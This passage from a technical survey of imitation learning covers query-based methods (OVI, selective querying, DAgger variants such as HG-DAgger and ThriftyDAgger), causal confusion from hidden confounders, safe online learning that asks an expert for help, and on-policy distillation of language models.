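Queries alone therefore don't explain OVI's success, since DAgger also used them, and values alone don't explain it either. But network width is only an indirect measure of what a learner can represent, and the experiments used a simplified version of OVI, with one policy for all steps, that the theorem doesn't cover. In a separate synthetic task, OVI approached the expert's return although its trajectories did not become more like the expert's.

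Values can also save computation. Suppose a language model writes a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of ten tokens. An earlier method that scores complete answers has to search $10^{20}$ of them, while OVI makes 20 successive choices among ten tokens. But the learner must be able to represent the value of every partial answer, and it needs an expert to query. Viano and colleagues leave open whether this would work with real language models.

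### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Unlike DAgger, a selective learner asks the expert only when it is unsure which action the expert would take. The simplest version assumes $B$ deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's, and two possible actions. The learner keeps every policy that agrees with all the expert's answers so far. If the remaining policies all choose the same action in a new state, that action must be the expert's, and the learner doesn't ask. Otherwise it takes the action most of them choose and then asks the expert.

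Each wrong action eliminates at least half of the remaining policies, so a learner that starts with $B$ policies makes at most $\log_2 B$ mistakes. Each query eliminates at least one policy, so the learner makes at most $B-1$ queries. With a million policies, that is at most 19 mistakes but up to 999,999 queries. The learner needs the most queries when every state separates only one policy from the rest. Selective querying saves many labels only if the states that come up tend to divide the remaining policies more evenly.

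If the expert sometimes acts at random, one answer no longer eliminates a policy. The learner can instead estimate the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the expert's most likely and second most likely actions, and query the expert when this estimate is small compared with its uncertainty. The number of answers needed to find out which of two actions the expert prefers is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the true margin. A driver who brakes 55% of the time in some state has a margin of 0.1, and one who brakes 95% of the time has a margin of 0.9, so learning the first driver's preference takes about 81 times as many answers.

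A small margin also means that the wrong choice disagrees with the expert only slightly more often than the right one. The learner can therefore stop asking once it knows the margin is below some threshold $\gamma_0$. In a table with $S$ entries, the number of queries is then at most of order $S\ln(S/\delta)/\gamma_0^2$. Regret here is the expected number of extra disagreements compared with always choosing the expert's most likely action. Each decision in a state with a small margin adds at most $\gamma_0$ to the regret. Lowering the threshold reduces the regret but increases the number of queries.

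Foster and colleagues note that active imitation algorithms by Sekhari and colleagues can also learn from less data under strong assumptions about the distribution of states, but don't deliberately explore. A learner that doesn't seek out states where it is uncertain may take a long time to encounter them.

The margin is not a reliable guide when there is a hidden confounder. Without the tail light, the motorway driver's answers look like coin flips to the learner, so the margin is zero and more answers will not increase it. The rule for giving up is also misleading, because a wrong action has serious consequences even though it hardly changes the rate of disagreement.

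### The rates side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors other than $\ln B$ and $\ln V$. A rate with $\Delta$ in the denominator gives the number needed, and every other rate gives the shortfall after $N$ units.

| Setting | Main assumption | What is counted | Rate | Does interaction help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a separate rule for each step | Deterministic expert | Trajectories or fully labelled episodes | $ST^2/N$ | Not in the worst case |
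| Same table | One mistake costs at most $u$ | Trajectories or fully labelled episodes | $ST^2/N$ offline, $SuT/N$ with queries | Yes, if $u$ is much smaller than $T$ |
| Same table | Environment known exactly | Trajectories | $ST^{3/2}/N$ | Knowledge of the environment helps, without queries |
| One policy for all steps | Class contains a deterministic expert | Trajectories or fully labelled episodes | $R\ln B/N$ | Not for every policy class |
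| One policy for all steps | Class contains a random expert | Trajectories or fully labelled episodes | $\sqrt{\sigma^2\ln B/N} + R\ln B/N$ | Not for every policy class |
| One policy for all steps | Deterministic expert, one mistake costs at most $u$ | Single labels | $RT\ln B/N$ offline, $uT\ln B/N$ with queries | Yes, if a query costs less than about $R/u$ recorded pairs |
| Value function only | One of $V$ candidates is correct | Trajectories offline, queries for OVI+ | At least $S/\Delta$ offline in the worst case, $T^3R^2\ln V/\Delta^2$ with queries | Yes, if there are many states |

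### The price of resolving causal ambiguity

The bounds for realizable, fully observed problems apply to performance in the environment that produced the demonstrations. They don't cover how many queries, episodes or demonstrations a learner needs to find out which features cause the expert's actions. In the warning-lamp model, cloning's guarantee holds whether the learner follows the hazard or the lamp, but a learner that follows the lamp loses that guarantee when the sensor breaks.

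These theorems do not apply when there is a hidden confounder, because they assume that the learner sees the state on which the expert's actions and the later costs depend. In the motorway example, an imitator that cannot see the tail light falls short by half the reward however many recordings it has, so no error bound that shrinks to zero with more recordings could hold.

Another result by Foster and colleagues comes closer to measuring how many episodes it takes to resolve the ambiguity. They take a problem with two candidate policies and add a state that the expert never visits but that reveals which policy is the expert's. Offline learners still have a shortfall of order $T/N$ in the worst case, and so does DAgger, because nothing in the algorithm directs it to that state. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the expert's policy with probability $1-\delta$ after on the order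 of $\ln(1/\delta)$ episodes, whatever the horizon. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but de Haan and colleagues' queries about states where the masked policies disagree follow the same principle.

The learner needs expert answers and enough episodes to reach states where those answers are useful. If the expert chooses between two actions and always answers correctly, each answer provides at most one bit of information, so distinguishing all 16,384 possible sets of causes in Hopper would take at least 14 answers. The robot's real actions are continuous, so each answer could reveal more. An answer is useful only in a state where the explanations predict different actions. If an episode contains such a state with probability $q$, the learner needs $1/q$ episodes on average to find one. When reaching the state takes ten correct choices in a row between two actions, a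 learner that acts at random needs about 1,000 episodes on average. In the warning-lamp model, $q$ is zero, so no number of episodes is enough.

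## Human supervisors and teacher models as the expert

A planning program can answer a query about any state, but a person watching a robot drift off course has to guess what they would do at the controls, without feeling how the robot responds.

### Labels from people without the controls

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured how much this matters. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster, with an overhead camera image as the policy's input. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For one policy, they then added 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot and marked with a mouse how it should have moved, which is the kind of label DAgger needs. The policies trained only on demonstrations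 succeeded in about 60% of test scenes, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on marked videos.

Five of the students later demonstrated the task and tried to reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. Their labels had a correlation with their movements of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The policies trained on labelled videos also had larger errors on held-out data, which Laskey and colleagues attribute partly to the complicated manoeuvres that a badly placed arm needs. Inconsistent labels would raise those errors too, so the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

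Even careful people can label inconsistently. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that humans act on memory as well as the current state, so they may respond differently to the same state on two occasions. A policy that receives only the current state can't distinguish those occasions.

The disadvantage disappeared with a perfect simulated supervisor. On 100 random grid worlds, labels on the learner's own states clearly helped a simple linear classifier, while a deep decision tree did equally well with either kind of data. This fits the later theory that interaction matters less when the learner can represent the expert's policy.

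Laskey and colleagues also prove that perfect labels can mislead a weak learner. In a driving version of their example with three junctions, the learner can represent only "always left" and "always right". The expert turns left at the first junction, but a quarter of the time the car skids to the right instead. After that, the expert keeps turning left on the left side of town and right on the right side. "Always left" disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per trip on average, and "always right" disagrees once.

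Suppose the only demonstration includes a skid. The labels are then left, right, right, so the learner adopts "always right". Every trip it makes produces the same three labels, so it never switches policy. Cloning would recover with more demonstrations, because most of them turn left throughout. The chance of the learner getting stuck this way is 1 in 4 after one demonstration and about 1 in 2,400 after ten. This failure is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, since "always right" is the better of the two policies on the states the learner collected.

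### Taking over the controls

In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the supervisor drive instead of asking what they would do. They argue that randomly switching control between a human and a policy, as in DAgger's early rounds, feels to the human like a delay in the controls and may make them overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the supervisor considers the situation unsafe. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. The method adds only the steps under human control to the training data.

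The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy drove more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels had deteriorated. They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that these data are too limited to be strong statistical evidence.

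The researchers also used the takeovers to identify when the policy was unreliable. The policy was a group of networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in states with disagreement above the threshold as in states below it.

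This study provides little evidence about causal confusion. The policy's input consisted of seven numbers: the car's position, heading and speed, its distances from the two lane edges, and its distances from the nearest car in each lane. The input did not directly include the previous command, so the improvement probably came from better coverage of dangerous states.

### Letting the robot ask

HG-DAgger needs someone to watch the robot all the time, and one person can't watch many robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request help on either of two grounds:

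- *Novelty.* Several policies, trained on different samples of the human's data, propose actions that differ widely.
- *Risk.* A second network estimates the discounted probability $\hat Q(s,a)$ that the robot will complete the task, and $1-\hat Q(s,a)$ is high.

The user chooses a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The human keeps control until the robot's proposals closely match the human's actions and the estimated risk is below its median. Training the risk network requires a signal that shows when the task is complete.

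In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, request help when they predict a large disagreement with the human. Each interactive method started from 30 demonstrations and then had 10,000 steps of practice, while cloning received extra demonstrations instead of the practice.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help |
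|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

The counts cover only successful training episodes. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than HG-DAgger but used more than twice as many human actions, so some of its advantage may come from extra labels. Extra labels can't explain all of the advantage, because a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49% of the time.

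Whether the human's work is lighter depends on what an interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per episode, $L$ the delay of switching to human control and back, and $I$ the number of human actions in a takeover. With the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger's burden is $0.88L + 43.6$ and HG-DAgger's is $1.49L + 20.3$. ThriftyDAgger's is lower only if a switch costs more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is HG-DAgger's main cost.

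In a study that included that burden, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and, with the robot-gated methods, played a card-matching game between requests. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 20.9 with LazyDAgger. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and the clone in none. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

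A novelty test based on disagreement among policies can miss causal confusion. If every network in the group has learned to brake only when the brake light is on, none will brake for a pedestrian while the light is off. Because their outputs agree, the test does not trigger a request for help. The risk network could learn to recognize such situations as risky, but perhaps only after several failures. A human watching the road would step in the first time. Gao and colleagues note more generally that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can make the robot less safe.

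### Corrections in recent robot systems

Human takeovers are now a common way to improve large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes two prominent systems. HIL-SERL combines reinforcement learning on a real robot with real-time human interventions, and RECAP trains a model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$ on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and remote-controlled corrections. *HIL-UMI* adds that corrections are hard to collect in many places at once because both the robots and the operators are expensive.

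*ALOE* (2026) trains a starting policy on a few demonstrations, then has a person watch the robot work. The person takes over when the robot is about to do damage, for instance by dropping a phone. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the person restores the scene to the point of failure and demonstrates how to finish. The system stores everything, including the robot's unaided attempts, and uses it to train the policy by reinforcement learning before the next round. The person steps in less often as the policy improves.

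Some newer systems allow for more than one acceptable correction. People correct some parts of a movement consistently and others loosely, so *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a human would correct a proposed action and how much that correction would vary in each dimension. Training then weights closeness to the human's correction in each dimension by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance. If an operator's corrections to a plug's position have a standard deviation of 1 mm sideways and 5 mm along the approach, the sideways direction gets 25 times the weight. Where the weight is low, the robot is freer to find a better movement by trial and error.

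*BEE* reports an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for RLT and 42.1% for DSRL, two competing methods. Its method also needed the fewest human interventions on every real-world task. These are large gains, but a comparison of complete training methods can't show how much came from the corrections or whether the robots stopped relying on nuisance variables. Better recovery or more precise movements could also raise the success rate.

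If a supervisor takes over only after a mistake, the demonstrations mostly show recovery, and the policy could learn to make the mistake and then repair it. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) proposes PHIL, a method that lets the operator inspect the robot's next movements and intervene before an error. PHIL then trains the policy to prefer the operator's movement to the one the robot had planned from the same state. On real manipulation tasks, policies trained on these early corrections made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on late corrections.

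Even taking over is difficult with more complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality. It cites evidence that a mismatch between the robot's posture and the operator's at takeover can cause a sudden jump and worse behaviour afterwards. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), the person draws a sketch on the camera image or gives a rough direction instead of controlling the robot remotely. The system turns this input into movements that follow it closely at first and the policy's usual behaviour later.

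### Why the supervisor stepped in

HG-DAgger records a correction only when the supervisor decides to take over, which creates a problem that DAgger's labels don't have. Kelly and colleagues write that decision as a function of the full state, while the policy receives only an observation of that state. If the supervisor takes over because of something the robot can't observe, that fact is a hidden confounder, because it influences both the correction and whether that correction enters the data.

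Let $o$ be the robot's observation and $u$ the hidden fact. The recorded corrections follow

$$P(a \mid o, \text{takeover}) = \sum_u P(u \mid o, \text{takeover})\,\pi^*(a \mid o, u),$$

whereas the expert's ordinary behaviour uses $P(u \mid o)$. The two agree if the decision to take over depends only on $o$.

In an invented example, a robot carries paper cups, and in one camera view the cup is slipping 5% of the time. The supervisor can hear it slip, but the camera doesn't show it. The right response is a firm grip when the cup slips and a gentle one otherwise. The original demonstrations contain 100 frames of this view. The robot then reaches the same view 1,000 times with a gentle grip, and the supervisor takes over the 50 times when the cup slips.

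| Training data for this view | Gentle grip | Firm grip | Share with a firm grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers | 95 | 55 | 37% |
| Demonstrations, takeovers and uncorrected steps | 1,045 | 55 | 5% |

If the policy trains on the demonstrations and takeovers, it will grip firmly seven times as often as the supervisor would, and crush cups. More takeovers make this worse. Treating the steps the supervisor didn't correct as approved restores the right proportion, which is one reason to keep them, although the supervisor may also tolerate a clumsy movement or fail to notice it. Even with the right proportion, the robot needs a touch sensor or a microphone to detect when the cup is slipping.

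If a policy receives recent history, the supervisor's actions during a takeover become part of its input. Those actions carry information about the hidden fact, which can lead to self-delusion when the robot later acts alone.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Most of the theory assumes that the learner can start a new episode after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the learner acts in one unbroken sequence of events and is never reset.

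It starts with a finite or countable list of possible expert policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every answer. It then does the following at each step:

1. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked policies.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives to that action, and acts on its own with that probability.
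3. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the expert to act.

In the brake-light example, suppose the list contains only "brake if there is a hazard" and "brake if the light is on", with equal prior weights, and both assume the driver makes a mistake in 5% of steps. There is a hazard and the light is off.

| Action | Probability under the hazard rule | Probability under the light rule | Learner acts alone with probability |
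|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Don't brake | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The learner asks the driver with probability 0.90. When the hazard and the light agree, the two rules give the same probabilities, so the learner never asks. If $\alpha = 0.005$ and the driver brakes both of the first two times the learner asks, the weight of the light rule falls to 1 in 362, and the learner discards the rule and stops asking. Its queries, much like those of de Haan and colleagues, therefore occur only where the causal hypotheses disagree, but the learner asks before acting and the driver's answer takes effect.

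As long as the true policy $\pi^*$ remains among those the learner keeps, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the expert would. If the expert would never run a red light, neither will the learner. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy always remains with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. In the example this is 99%. They also bound the amount of help the learner needs. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a question at step $t$ and $A$ is the number of actions, then

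$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so questions become rarer over time, though the learner may never stop asking. The bound is very loose. For the two driving rules it is 960 million, although two answers may be enough.

Another theorem shows that if an accident is sufficiently unlikely when the expert acts, it is also unlikely when the learner does. With the same numbers and 100 steps, the guarantee places no limit on the learner's risk unless the expert's probability of causing the accident is below about $10^{-9{,}200}$. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but it is too weak to certify a real car.

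A simulation gives a better idea of how many queries the learner needs. The learner chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 possible expert policies, and a client left if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run, roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The possible policies included the expert's true policy, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$, and they have no general method for estimating it.

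Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace Bayesian inference with an assumption about similar situations. They call the expert a mentor. At step $t$ the learner receives an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids a catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet. The learner never observes it. The regret is the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chance of surviving all $T$ steps:

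$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

This standard is much stricter than the usual average because it multiplies the payoffs. A learner with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step looks almost perfect on average, but its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 1 in 22,000.

The assumption, called "local generalisation", is that if the learner uses the mentor's answer for $x'$ in a different situation $x$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Plaut and colleagues prove that this isn't enough by itself. Without further restrictions, any learner whose rate of questions falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. For instance, if each situation is far from all earlier ones and the safe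 action is unpredictable, past answers don't help, and the learner risks catastrophe whenever it doesn't ask.

The positive result requires a class of mentor policies that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever a pedestrian is closer than some fixed distance, and the learner knows the form of this rule but not the distance. Once it knows that the mentor brakes at 20 metres but not at 30, only the distances in between are in doubt, and each answer about one of them narrows the gap. An adversary could keep placing pedestrians inside the gap. If the distances instead come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small range, pedestrians appear in the gap less and less often as it narrows. Under such conditions, both the total regret and the rate of questions go to zero as $T$ grows.

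Both guarantees depend on what the learner can see. If two situations look identical to it but require different actions, for example because a pedestrian is outside the camera's view, the distance between them is zero and local generalisation fails. Cohen and colleagues' learner has the same weakness, since its list contains only policies that depend on the shared history. Both models also assume that the expert answers before anything happens, which a driver who has been reading a newspaper can't do in half a second.

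### Teacher models

Labelling fatigue and delayed controls are not problems when the expert is a language model. In distillation, a small language model (the student) learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one (the teacher). Viano and colleagues treat this as imitation learning and cite Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) as examples. The text so far is the state, and the next token, a word or part of a word, is the action. Training the student on the teacher's text is then behavioural cloning.

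On-policy distillation uses the student's text instead.

1. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. At every position, the teacher reads the prompt and the student's text up to that point, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, a common choice of loss is

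$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

This follows DAgger's principle, except that training usually draws fresh answers in each round instead of keeping all the old ones.

The teacher's answers also contain more information than a person's. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish the "hard label" usual in imitation learning, such as "turn right", from the "soft label" of distillation, such as an 80% probability of turning right and 20% of turning left. A learner that receives only hard labels would need 64 of them to estimate the 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, while one soft label gives the exact figure. Soft labels therefore remove much of the querying needed to find out which of two nearly equal actions an expert prefers.

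A perfectly consistent teacher can still give unhelpful advice. Suppose the student makes an arithmetic mistake and then carries the wrong figure through correctly. The loss is high at the mistake, so the student can learn where it went wrong. Afterwards the loss may be low, because the teacher is continuing the same text and might carry the wrong figure through too. The student then gets no example of going back to correct the error. DAgger has the same problem when the expert in the falling car keeps the wheel straight.

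For agents that use tools, an action may be a whole command. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, the student works on a task, the teacher writes the command it would have given at each point, and the student trains on the teacher's commands. This teaches the student what to do after its own commands fail, but it needs a safe environment to practise in, since a command can delete files.

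Viano and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect gains here, because a student typically can't represent its teacher's policy exactly. But their experiments didn't add or remove a misleading input, so the results concern the student's capacity and how errors accumulate, and don't test for causal confusion.

Suppose a student agent learns to write software from a teacher that stops work when all the tests pass, and in the teacher's recordings the log always shows "build finished" at the same moment. The student could learn to stop at that line. If its own builds sometimes finish while tests are failing, the teacher's labels will contradict the habit. If they never do, more labels won't correct it, although the student may complete more tasks because it has learned to recover from failed commands. To find out which cue the student uses, an engineer can insert the line into a log with failing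 tests and see whether the student stops.
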